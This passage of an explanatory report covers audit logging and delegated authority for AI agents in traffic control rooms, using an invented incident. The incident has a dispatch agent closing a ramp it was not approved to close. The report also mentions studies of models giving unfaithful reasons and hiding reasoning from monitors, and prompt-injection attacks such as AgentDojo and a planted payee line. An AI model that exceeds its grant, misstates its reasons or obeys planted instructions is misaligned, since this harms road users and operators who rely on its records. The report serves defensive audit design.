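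If an operator logs a million barrier commands but no record links a command to an approval, an auditor cannot tell whether any of them complied with the approval rule. Logging more events without that link does not help. The auditor also cannot check any other rule that depends on the link, such as a rule that an approval expires after an hour or that an agent may use it only once.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the word "required". An auditor can sometimes find a violation even when a field is missing. If a rule demands both an approval and a closure of under 30 minutes, a two-hour closure breaks the rule whether or not anyone recorded an approval. A rule may also remain undecidable even when every field appears somewhere in the record. For example, an approval number on the command for ramp A does not show whether anyone approved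 the command for ramp B.

The idea of a third outcome is older than today's agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treated each fact in a log as true, false or unknown, because real logs are often incomplete.

Software without the third outcome tends to treat an unrecorded approval as one that nobody gave. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to find. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined contained an explicit approval, so rules that required approval before a risky action flagged every risky action, legitimate or not. The rules caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged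 29.3% of the harmless runs. An auditor who made the same mistake with the invented incident would accuse the dispatch agent over ramp A as well as ramp B.

### Fields for each kind of agent

In 2017, well before agents reached control rooms, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a device that continuously records a robot's sensor inputs, its outputs to motors and its internal status, and overwrites the oldest data when it is full. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) sets out a draft open standard. This design suits a single robot, but when several agents and people share the work, each record must also show what prompted the action and who authorised it.

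Every event record needs the time, the person or agent that acted, the object it acted on, the earlier records it responded to, the authority it relied on and the result. Kekatos and colleagues propose a similar list of twelve fields, which includes the state of the object before and after the action. The earlier state matters for a barrier because a command to close a ramp that is already closed has no effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds the exact version of the model and of the system around it, along with a log of changes between versions.

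The remaining fields depend on the agent's job. The table below applies the proposition's test to the four kinds of transport agent by considering which rules an operator would plausibly set for each and which fields those rules need.

| Agent | Additional fields | What they help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sensor inputs, model version, confidence, threshold, suppressed alerts | Whether the agent detected the danger, and why nobody heard about it if it did |
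| Warning | Rule that set the level, recipients, delivery, acknowledgement | Whether the right person received the warning in time |
| Emergency command | Options shown, plan version, approver, time taken | What the approver chose between, and which plan they approved |
| Dispatch | Objectives, constraints, command identifiers, feedback from the device | What the agent was trying to achieve, and what the equipment did |

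A monitoring agent's record must contain both its confidence and the threshold for sending an alert. If the agent was 78% confident of a crash and the threshold was 80%, it worked as configured when it sent no alert, and the investigator next needs to find out who set the threshold. The record must also include suppressed alerts, so that the investigator can tell whether a filter discarded a true alarm or the camera missed the crash.

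Delivery and acknowledgement are separate fields because a message can reach a console when nobody is sitting at it. If the record gives only the time of sending, an investigator can't tell whether the officer was slow to respond or the connection failed.

In emergency command, the most important field is probably what the approver saw. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes the information available to an agent when it chose an action, to a checkpoint before the action went ahead, and to an assessor reading the finished log. The same distinction protects people from being judged on information they didn't have. An investigator with the full log knows that the dispatch agent was about to close two ramps, but the officer saw a proposal to close one. Plan versions matter too, because an agent may revise a plan between showing it and carrying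 it out.

Dispatch agents need a record of objectives because two agents with the same data can behave very differently. An agent that minimises total delay may send traffic down an ambulance's route, while one constrained to keep that route clear would avoid it. If the operator left that constraint out, responsibility lies with a decision made months earlier by whoever configured the agent. Dispatch records also have to separate proposed commands from executed ones, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence* does, because a safety check or a faulty motor may prevent a command from being carried out as proposed.

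*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that links between records matter. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tried to find the step where each fault started. They found it in 98.3% of runs using all their fields, in 48.3% without the fields that link a piece of information to its source, and in 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. They designed both the faults and the record format, so an operator shouldn't expect 98.3% on real accidents, but the size of the drop suggests that the linking fields should be the last to be cut.

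Shah and Kathrotia also recommend that the code around a model write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. For the dispatch agent, this means the software that transmits a barrier command should log it, and the agent should be unable to edit the entry.

### The invented incident as event records

The table shows the incident with most of these fields. The acknowledgement, the alternatives, the reopening, the version numbers and the queued command's time of issue are new details. A "standing grant" is permission the operator gave in advance for routine actions. All ten records would also carry the same trace identifier, a label that lets an auditor join the records from every step of one task.

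| No. | Time | Who acted | Event | Responds to | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:42:10 | Monitoring agent 3.4 | Detects slowdown; confidence 0.91, threshold 0.80 | Cameras 12 and 13 | Standing grant | Passed to warning agent |
| 2 | 07:42:40 | Warning agent 2.0 | Raises serious alert under level rule 7 | 1 | Standing grant | Delivered 07:42:41 |
| 3 | 07:42:58 | Duty officer | Acknowledges alert | 2 | Duty roster | Alert acknowledged |
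| 4 | 07:43:05 | Emergency-command agent 5.1 | Proposes plan 1 (close ramp A) and shows two alternatives | 2 | Standing grant | Displayed to officer |
| 5 | 07:43:50 | Duty officer | Approves plan 1: ramp A, 30 minutes | 4 | Duty roster | Approval P1 |
| 6 | 07:44:00 | Dispatch agent 1.8 | Command C1: close ramp A | 5 | P1 | Barrier down 07:44:06 |
| 7 | 07:44:00 | Dispatch agent 1.8 | Command C2: close ramp B | 5 | P1 | Barrier down 07:44:06 |
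| 8 | 07:49:20 | Dispatch agent 1.8 | Command C3: divert traffic | 1 | Standing grant | Executed 07:49:42 |
| 9 | 07:49:30 | Duty officer | Takes manual control | Own decision | Duty roster | Control confirmed |
| 10 | 08:06:00 | Duty officer | Reopens both ramps and returns control | Own decision | Duty roster | Barriers up |

An investigator can now trace ramp B back from record 7 to records 5 and 4, neither of which mentions it. The investigator can also see that the dispatch agent attached the officer's approval to a closure the officer had not approved. Someone who read only the command would probably take the attached approval as proof of permission.

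### Five rules and two logs

The full record can be compared with a log that has only the five fields the Jiangsu highway standard names for its operation log: time, device, operator, content and result. The comparison assumes that the operator has five rules. It also assumes, in the shorter log's favour, that this log has a line for each of the same ten events, with a brief description such as "close barrier" or "approve plan" as the content. The time logged for a command is when it was issued.

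| Rule | Fields beyond the five | Five-field log | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody acknowledged the alert within 60 seconds | None | Complied | Complied |
| Each closure command cited an earlier approval | Approval number | Undecidable | Complied |
| Each closure stayed within the approval it cited | Ramp and duration approved | Undecidable | Violated by ramp B |
| No agent command ran after manual control began | Issuer, time of execution | Undecidable | Violated by C3 |
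| Only released versions acted | Version | Undecidable | Complied, if the release register lists all four versions |

The five-field log is enough to decide only one of the five rules, while the full record is enough to decide all five. Both logs contain every event, so the difference is due entirely to the fields they record.

An auditor can tell from the shorter log whether the acknowledgement rule was followed, because that requires only two times, which are 18 seconds apart. This works only if a single alert was open. With two open, the auditor would also need an alert number to know which one the officer had acknowledged.

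The shorter log shows one approval followed by two closures, so the approval might have covered ramp A, ramp B or both. A careful officer could have settled this by typing "ramp A, 30 minutes" into the content field, but an operator can't rely on every officer to do that in fog with a serious alert on the screen. In the full record, both closures follow the rule on citing an approval, but the ramp B closure breaks the rule on staying within it. An operator that checked only for an approval number would miss this.

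Whether C3 broke the rule on manual control depends on when it ran, but the shorter log records only when it was issued, ten seconds before the takeover. The full record shows a violation, provided that the clocks used to time C3's run and the takeover agree to within 12 seconds. If the rule applied to when agents issue commands instead, C3 would not have broken it, so the operator should decide which time the rule refers to before an accident happens.

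These percentages depend on the choice of rules, so they shouldn't be taken as general scores for the logs. Adding four rules about response times, which could be checked with any log that records times, would raise the five-field log from 20% to 56% without improving it. The full record's 100% is also unimpressive, since it is easy to design fields around five known rules. If a sixth rule required the officer to read the alternatives before approving, neither log would be enough to check it. The full record shows that the alternatives were on the screen for 45 seconds, but not that the officer looked at them.

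### Whether an agent's written reasons show why it acted

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain why they acted. It is part of the model's output, and the computation that selected the action may have depended on something else. The hope that such a record would explain a decision goes back to the ethical black box, a log of a robot's internal ethical reasoning. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), this log would let investigators discover "exactly why" the robot had made a wrong decision. That was a fair expectation for a robot whose recorded internal states were the steps of its decision procedure.

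Researchers have tested whether models admit what influenced their answers by putting hints in questions. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that relied on a hint admitted it less than 20% of the time. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a real security incident at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the model often gave invalid justifications for its actions. The model also frequently acted against its own answers to direct questions about whether the action would do harm.

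Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning can faithfully reflect how it reached a decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, though they can still omit key factors, and the results vary with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. If so, an agent's working for a complicated evacuation plan deserves more weight than its one-line reason for closing a ramp, a decision it could have made without writing anything.

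That distinction may be losing its value. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models for properties that let people follow what agents do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), explains that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps. They are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though the study does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

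The best policy is to keep the written reasons and treat them as leads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly recommends that developers monitor such text live alongside other safety methods, because it is informative but imperfect and possibly fragile. If the dispatch agent wrote that ramps A and B share one barrier, an investigator can look for that specific error in the agent's map data. The text is also good evidence about the officer, because the reasons shown on screen may have persuaded the officer to approve.

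To test whether a stated reason was the real one, an investigator can rerun the same version of the agent on the same inputs, with only the factor in question changed, and see whether the action changes. This usually takes many repetitions because outputs vary, and it is impossible if the operator didn't keep the version and the inputs. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, using small models to rank the parts of an agent's history that an action probably came from. The ranking comes from a different model from the one that acted, so it is also only a lead.

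For many questions of responsibility, the agent's reasons don't matter. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may execute, rechecks past permissions using only the record of the action and deliberately excludes the agent's reasoning. Closing ramp B was outside the approval even if the agent wrote that it was helping the ambulance. Some transport agents, such as the learned speed-limit controllers near Nashville, select a speed limit without writing any reasons.

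### Why recording everything is not enough

An operator might object that it doesn't need to choose fields because storage is cheap enough to keep everything. This has some merit, because rules change. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) points out that a monitoring program that stores only what today's rule needs often cannot apply a new rule to past events. An operator will therefore benefit later from keeping somewhat more than its current rules require.

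A record can show an approval only if the procedure gives someone a chance to approve. Kekatos and colleagues found that each AgentDojo run contains exactly one message from the user, at the start, so the user could not approve anything later and an approval field would have been empty in all 6,899 runs. In another public collection, where agents have to ask for confirmation before they change anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained a clear permission before the change. If a control room's dispatch agent acts on plans without asking, the approval field will stay empty, however much data the room stores, until an approval step is added to the procedure.

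A large record can also contain false material. In the same study, the researchers planted a single line that made an attacker's bank account look like a known payee. A simple check then missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. When they changed the check to accept only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, the planted line never worked. A forged message that resembles a sensor report could mislead a traffic audit in a similar way. A field that ties each reading to the request or device that produced it protects against this.

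Storage costs and privacy are reasons to limit what an operator keeps. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand event records take up about half a megabyte, while a thousand screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or more. Video from thousands of cameras would take far more. Complete logs may also show number plates, faces and staff conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, extending it when an investigation needs them, and redacting sensitive material from incident reports. An operator could reasonably keep the small structured records for years and the video for months. It should not plan on filling gaps afterwards, because software can sometimes infer which agent wrote a surviving text but cannot recreate an approval number that nobody recorded.

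### What formal analysis cannot show

The proposition identifies rules that a record cannot decide, but it does not show that the record is true. If people share a login, record 5 could name the wrong person without lowering any of the measures.

A log that contains no takeover may not show whether nobody took over or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but regard the measurement problem as open. An operator could partly solve it by recording every minute who has control, even if nothing has changed.

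They also acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of a working system and that most of their supporting evidence comes from their own tools. They offer no method for setting the thresholds and no proof that five dimensions are enough. They mention that agents with physical effects or real-time safety constraints might need additional dimensions, and most transport agents that issue commands fit that description. One plausible addition is the physical state of the world, since a perfect record of a barrier command doesn't show whether a lorry was underneath.

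The analysis covers only rules that software can check. More fields in the record would help an expert apply a sensible rule like "Close no more ramps than necessary", but the expert would still have to judge what was necessary.

Even a complete record may not settle who was responsible. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) model groups of people and agents and set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individual members. Nobody bears responsibility without having contributed to the outcome, nobody bears more than they could have foreseen, at least one member bears a meaningful share for every type of outcome, and the shares add up to the whole. They prove that no assignment can meet all four conditions when people and agents influence each other in a loop and the agents' autonomy exceeds a threshold that can be calculated for the group. Autonomy here combines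 how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Better logs do not remove the problem, because it arises even when everyone knows exactly what happened.

The theorem holds within a simplified model, which Tibebu and Shemtaga checked on 3,000 artificial groups and no real ones. The condition that the shares must add up to the whole is also open to dispute, because people already accept that some harm is nobody's fault. An accident in fog might be partly nobody's fault. The law also does not always need individual shares to make somebody pay. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several parties liable together for one indivisible harm.

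## How authority is granted, passed on and checked

In the invented incident, the dispatch agent could cite approval P1 for ramp B because nothing checked the command against the approval. An authorisation chain links each grant of authority to the grant it came from. Software can then make that check before the barrier moves, and an auditor can repeat it afterwards.

### From the road authority to the barrier

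For ramp A, a complete chain might look like this (the twelve ramps and the barrier agent are new details):

1. The road authority gives the post of duty officer the power to open or close any of the district's twelve ramps, A to L.
2. The officer on shift approves plan 1, which closes ramp A for 30 minutes.
3. The operator's authorisation server gives the dispatch agent a credential, a digital proof of permission, to close ramp A until 08:13:50.
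4. The dispatch agent gives a narrower credential to a barrier agent, which runs the motors. It allows one closure of ramp A, before 07:45:00.
5. The controller on the barrier checks the credential and lowers the barrier.

The transport authority grants the power to a post rather than a named person because staff change every shift. An auditor therefore needs the duty roster for the shift in question to identify who held the post. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's authority against the same versioned record that governs the organisation's human delegates. A control room using this protocol would keep one register for officers and agents, including its old versions.

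*SentinelAgent* (2026) formally defines a valid authorisation chain. The chain starts with a human, whoever receives one grant issues the next, and each grant contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a missing or substituted grant is detectable. Someone investigating a ramp closure would want to go one step above the human officer, to whatever gave the officer's post its powers.

### The narrowing rule

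Each grant must lie within the one above it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes this as a formula:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the holder at step i of the chain, S(pᵢ) is that holder's scope, and S_role(pᵢ) is the most that a holder in that role may ever do. Combining two scopes with ⊓ keeps only the resources, actions and classes of data that both allow, and forbids everything that either forbids. The dispatch agent's role might cover all twelve ramps, but the officer's approval covers only ramp A, and {A, B, …, L} ∩ {A} = {A}. Ramp B is outside the agent's scope, so the agent cannot pass permission for it on to the barrier agent. Muruaga's scope has no component for time, so an operator would add a rule that no grant may outlast its parent.

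The infrastructure has to calculate an agent's scope, because the agent could make errors in its own favour. *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks the chain from the last grant back to the first, verifying at each step that the signature is valid, that the grant stays within the authority it came from, and that nobody has revoked it. It treats a request for wider authority as malformed. With such a check, the barrier on ramp B would have stayed up.

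The rule is harder to apply when scopes are more complicated than a list of ramps. For example, it is unclear whether permission to close ramp A includes permission to let through one car a minute. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that narrowing needs an agreed ordering of scopes, which depends on the field. Somebody at the operator, preferably with knowledge of traffic, has to decide such cases in advance.

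The top of the chain is also a weak point. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, notes that some designs use a model to choose the initial scope, and the cryptography only stops later grants from expanding it. If a model had turned "clear the area around the crash" into "close ramps A and B", every later check would still have passed.

### Tokens, expiry and revocation

Most of these designs record a grant of authority in a token, a small piece of data that the issuer signs with a secret key. Anybody with the matching public key can check who issued the token and that nobody has altered it since.

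OAuth is a widely used family of protocols that let one program act on a person's behalf without the person's password. One of its standards, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program swaps one token for another and how the new token can show who acts for whom. If the duty officer's authority passed through the dispatch agent to the barrier agent, the new token would name the officer as its subject. An "act" (actor) claim would name the barrier agent, and a second "act" claim nested inside it would name the dispatch agent as the previous actor. A separate "may_act" claim can name who is eligible to act for the subject.

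This history is useful to an auditor but does not limit anything by itself. Jones and colleagues require the recipient to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The limit on ramps would have to be in the token's scope, and the standard leaves the meaning of scopes to each service. Muruaga also criticises the fact that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed along it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications have no consistent profile for representing these relationships, so two suppliers may record the same chain differently.

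A transaction token covers a single task and usually expires within minutes. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) gives each token a unique transaction identifier, which can serve as a trace identifier. The design also covers tasks that software starts by itself, as the monitoring agent did when it detected the slowdown. But each program must pass the token on unmodified, so its scope does not narrow. The token is also valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, and a road operator and an ambulance service would probably be two domains. The specification is a working-group draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and is not yet a standard.

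Short token lifetimes don't solve the problem of the queued command, C3. It ran 22 seconds after the dispatch agent issued it, so even a one-minute token would still have been valid. To stop C3, the takeover would have had to cancel the agent's authority, and the device would have had to check for cancellation when it ran the command.

Neither happens automatically. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, exchanging a token does not tightly link the old one to the new one, and the standard leaves passing on a revocation to each implementation. The officer could therefore cancel the dispatch agent's token while the barrier agent's token still worked. The Jiangsu Internet Association's standard for vehicle networks allows up to a minute for a change to an agent's permissions to take effect. C3 ran twelve seconds after the takeover, so it could have run on a fully compliant system.

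When an officer takes over from an agent, suspending the agent's authority may be better than revoking it, since the officer usually hands control back. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority granted to an agent from the part it can currently exercise, so the system can restrict the agent at once without revoking the grant.

### The proposal for authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside service could verify that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has given it the necessary permission. The proposal extends OAuth and its companion for logging in, OpenID Connect, so that organisations can build on systems they already run.

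The proposal uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two and contains the scope of the agent's authority, the expiry time and a way to check for revocation. A barrier controller that received all three could tell the duty officer from the dispatch agent. The "operator" field in the Jiangsu highway standard doesn't guarantee that the two can be distinguished.

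South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("relieve congestion at the junction") from limits on resources ("the barrier on ramp A"). They argue for basing controls on resource limits, because resources can be listed and ordinary software can enforce the list, while people and models may interpret a task description differently. An officer could still type an instruction in plain language. A model would translate it into a formal rule, and the officer would review the rule before it took effect.

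This suits control rooms quite well, since barriers, signals and signs already have identifiers. The weak point is the review, which depends on how much attention the officer gives it. The proposal is also a framework that leaves the reliability of the translation to later work.

### Records of authority as it changes

An auditor wants to know what an agent was allowed to do at 07:44:00 on a morning months ago, but a token controls what the agent can do now. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) address this problem in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual draft dated 7 September 2026. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. It expires in March 2027 unless they update it.

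In their architecture, each party writes its own part of the log, without a central observer. The user's side records prompts, approvals and refusals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the service carrying out a request records what it received. In the invented incident, these three would be the officer's console, the dispatch agent and the barrier controllers. If the agent's record listed only ramp A while the controller on ramp B had recorded an order to close, the mismatch would show that either the agent was faulty or the order was forged.

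The draft proposes four types of record:

- An interaction record covers what passed between a person and an agent, such as the officer's approval.
- An action record covers an operation at the point where it took effect, with the agent, the person it acted for and the authority it used.
- A delegation record covers a grant from one party to another, with its scope and constraints.
- An authorisation-transition record covers a change in permissions, with the state before and after, the trigger and the person or agent responsible.

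Authorisation-transition records are the most original part, because most logs treat permission as a fixed setting. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat it as a state that changes over time, so that an auditor can replay the records in order and find the authority in force at any moment. For the dispatch agent, assuming that a takeover suspends all its authority, the replay would give:

| From | Trigger | Dispatch agent's authority |
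|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | Standing grant | Divert traffic |
| 07:43:50 | Officer approves plan 1 | Divert traffic; close ramp A until 08:13:50 |
| 07:49:30 | Officer takes manual control | None |
| 08:06:00 | Officer returns control | Divert traffic; ramp A unclear |

The auditor can see that the agent had no authority over ramp B at 07:44:00 and no authority at all when C3 ran. The operator may never have considered whether the approval for ramp A, shown in the last row with 7 minutes and 50 seconds left, should revive when the officer returned control. If it did, the agent could have closed the ramp that the officer had just reopened. The safer rule is probably that a takeover ends every approval for a particular task, while standing grants resume.

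The architecture works only after the event, since using the records to block actions is outside its scope. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that it cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among everyone involved. Having one operator run the console, the agent, the barriers and the archive is close to such collusion, so someone else should hold at least one set of records.

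### Four different findings about authority

"The agent acted without permission" can describe quite different failures. The ramp B closure would lead to a different finding under each of these sets of facts:

| Finding | Facts about ramp B | Evidence needed | Next thing to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | A test program with no grant for any barrier closed the ramp | Complete list of grants | How the program could reach the barrier |
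| Authority exceeded | The dispatch agent had a grant for ramp A only | The grant and the command | Why nothing compared them |
| Valid authority used badly | The grant covered both ramps, but traffic data showed no need to close B | What the agent knew and its objectives | How the operator configured the agent |
| Authority that should never have been granted | A standing order let the agent close any ramp without checking ambulance routes | Who issued the order, and on what assessment | Why the issuer thought it safe |

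Software can find a missing or exceeded grant by comparing commands with the authorisation chain, but if the record of grants is incomplete, the answer cannot be determined. The other two findings need human judgement, which better tokens cannot replace. Muruaga says that his model limits which authority an agent can exercise and does not determine whether an authorised action was the right one.

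An outsider can trick a program into using its valid permissions on the outsider's behalf. Security researchers call such a program a "confused deputy". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes an agent that reads a planted instruction in an email and passes it to another agent, which has a valid credential for payments. The payment service can verify the credential but can't detect that the instruction came from the email. A forged sensor report could lead to a ramp closure in the same way, even if every signature is valid.

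Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Closing either of two ramps may be fine, but closing both could cut off a hospital. Muruaga's scopes therefore include forbidden combinations, which the system checks against everything the agent has already done in that session. This check can catch only the combinations that someone has listed.

### Standing orders and emergency powers

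An agent that schedules thousands of ships or retimes a hundred junctions acts under a standing order, without anyone approving each command. Under China's three classes of decision, its actions become ones it may take autonomously. In TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, the software founder Petr Svoboda argues that such an order moves the human decision earlier but does not remove it. He imagines a transport management system that adjusts its own schedule under a general permission, and staff who discover eight hours later that the change has made it miscalculate customs tariffs on one route.

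Svoboda recommends that the record separately identify the agent that made the change, the person who delegated the authority, the policy that allowed this particular change, and the owner who accepted the risk. This would help in C3, where the agent diverted traffic under a standing grant and no officer approved the diversion individually. The investigator should ask who issued the grant and whether that person considered ambulances. The operator therefore has to keep every version of its standing orders, with names and dates, for at least as long as it keeps the commands issued under them.

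Emergency powers are standing orders that take effect only in an emergency. They comply with the narrowing rule as long as someone higher in the chain granted them beforehand. An officer who needs to close a ramp in the next district, which is outside the post's powers, must get a new grant from whoever controls that ramp. The only evidence of that grant may be a record of a telephone call.

It is difficult to establish whether an emergency existed. The Jiangsu Internet Association's vehicle-network standard lets a vehicle's agent brake by itself when the risk of a collision is at least 90%. When there is no emergency, the agent must first coordinate with nearby vehicles and roadside agents. The agent presumably also estimates the risk, so its own estimate determines how much authority it has. Surapani and colleagues warn in general about permissions that depend on facts supplied by the model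 they are meant to control. An investigator would need the estimate, the threshold and the underlying sensor data, which the operator may delete after three months.

A power that starts automatically should also end automatically. If an emergency grant has no expiry, an agent may still be using it the next day, after the weather has cleared, and the record will show valid authority throughout.

A barrier that has lost its connection can't check whether anyone has revoked an agent's credential. If it rejects all commands, it may stay open in front of a crash, but if it accepts them, it may act on commands from an agent that an officer has already stopped. The better choice probably differs between devices, and the operator should record the choice made for each.

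### Shared accounts and nominal approvals

An authorisation chain breaks if its links identify the wrong party. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which an agent keeps its own identity while acting for someone, from impersonation, in which the recipient of a request cannot tell the agent from whoever it acts for. Giving an agent an officer's login is impersonation. Svoboda calls this one of the simplest ways to connect an agent to an existing system and one of the most damaging to accountability, because the log will record the agent's actions as the officer's.

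If several officers share a login, the authorisation chain ends at an account, and the investigator has to work out who was using it from the roster or from what staff remember. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", unregistered scripts and assistants that staff connect using shared keys. They suggest that heavy approval procedures encourage this, so registering an agent should be easier than hiding one.

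With separate accounts, the record shows who clicked "approve", but that person may not have properly reviewed the request. South and colleagues use the term "prompt fatigue" when frequent requests lead people to grant permission without a proper review. Such a nominal approval still counts as a grant, so the agent that relied on it stayed within its authority, but it is poor evidence that a person made the decision.

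The pattern of an officer's approvals can suggest whether they are reviewing proposals, although no field in the record can prove that somebody thought about one. The duty officer took 45 seconds over plan 1, which is enough time to read a short plan. An officer who approves 200 plans in a shift, each within two seconds, and never rejects or changes one is almost certainly not reviewing them. The operator should check for this before an accident, for example by including an obviously wrong plan in a drill.

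Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show the exact operation, its target, the information that influenced it and the alternatives, including a narrower approval. They also recommend asking only when the answer matters. If the operator's procedure demands hundreds of approvals an hour, whoever designed it bears much of the responsibility for approvals that are only nominal.

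### Permissions by role or by task

The Jiangsu vehicle-network standard uses role-based permissions, which let an agent do whatever its role allows. The alternative is to grant authority for each task, as with the approval for ramp A. Which method is used can change an audit's finding. If the dispatch agent's role let it operate all twelve barriers and no rule required a separate approval, it had the authority to close ramp B but used it badly. If it had been granted authority only for ramp A, closing ramp B exceeded that authority.

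Roles are easy to administer and explain, and they still work when there is no time to get approval. If a lorry fire spreads towards ramp B, an agent with a role can close the ramp at once, while an agent with a task grant has to wait for the officer. Svoboda also objects that if a person must approve everything, the AI's speed is wasted while it waits for replies.

Task grants give an investigator far more information. Each one shows what a person intended, for which ramp and for how long, so a command outside it stands out. They also limit the damage from a faulty or deceived agent. In tests on AgentDojo, a public collection of planted attacks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly, as if the model had already been deceived. Limits on scope and combinations cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero. Binding the agent to its declared task reduced destructive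 actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. However, agents did worse at their legitimate work, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Surapani and colleagues favour combining roles with task grants, which seems right for transport. A role can set the outer limit and cover small, reversible actions such as adding five seconds of green time. Closing a ramp or sending traffic down a new route can delay an ambulance, so these actions should require a task grant, with a written emergency power for cases that cannot wait.

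### Evidence from outside transport

Engineers have built and tested several of these designs, but only on software agents that handle email, files and payments. The tests show that chains are quick to check and add little data. *AIP* (2026) reports that verifying a compact token takes 0.049 milliseconds in its faster version, and that each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. A chain of three delegations would add about a kilobyte to a barrier command. The implementation also rejected all 600 attacks its developers tried.

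Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach can never grow from one step of a chain to the next. The proof assumes that nobody has broken into the system that makes the decisions or stolen its keys. It applies to barriers as much as to email, because it concerns sets of permissions, whatever they are for.

A lost percentage point of "utility" could matter far more on a road than in these tests, because a barrier that refuses a valid command may let cars drive into a crash, whereas an assistant that can't send an email tries again later. Many barrier and signal controllers are old, and some may be unable to verify a signature or keep time accurately enough to enforce an expiry. Tests of this kind also don't measure how a duty officer behaves at the end of a night shift.

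Practice elsewhere isn't far ahead. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within the authority that person had delegated, and contest them afterwards. An operator could start by running the checks without letting them block anything. After a few months it would have a list of the commands the checks would have refused, and staff could count how many had been necessary.

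## Joining logs and protecting them from alteration

The invented incident's ten records fitted into one table, but a real investigator would have to assemble that table from several systems. The officer's approval might be in the control-room console, the commands in the dispatch agent's log, the barrier movements in the controllers beside the ramps, and the ambulance's journey in a contractor's database. Even in separate databases, these records form a unified log if they share formats, identifiers and a time reference, so that an investigator can read them as one sequence. The investigator also has to know whether anyone has altered or removed a record since the incident.

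### Identifiers and event names

A trace identifier joins records only if every system copies it. *AIAuditTrack* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for AI programs that different companies run. The first program to receive a request obtains an identifier and passes it to every program it calls. The caller and the recipient each record the exchange, so an investigator can compare the two records.

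The Jiangsu Internet Association's vehicle-network standard has a different kind of identifier, for a vehicle or other target. An agent creates it when the target enters the monitored area and passes it to the next agent with the target's position and speed. This would let an investigator follow the ambulance from camera to camera, but it wouldn't show which task had put traffic in its way. To show that, the diversion command would need a trace identifier too. An old signal controller may have no field for one, so the operator's software would have to record which task each of the controller's own command numbers belongs to.

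Event names also have to match across suppliers. If one supplier logs a takeover as "override" and another as "manual mode", a search for either term will miss the other supplier's takeovers. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with twelve mandatory fields and seven event types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, and change in the agent's running state, such as a pause.

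None of the seven types is a takeover. If an officer took control unprompted, one supplier might record it as a "pause" with a "manual" trigger and another might use an optional field for human overrides, and both could be following the format. Transport operators would have to agree on an eighth type for takeovers.

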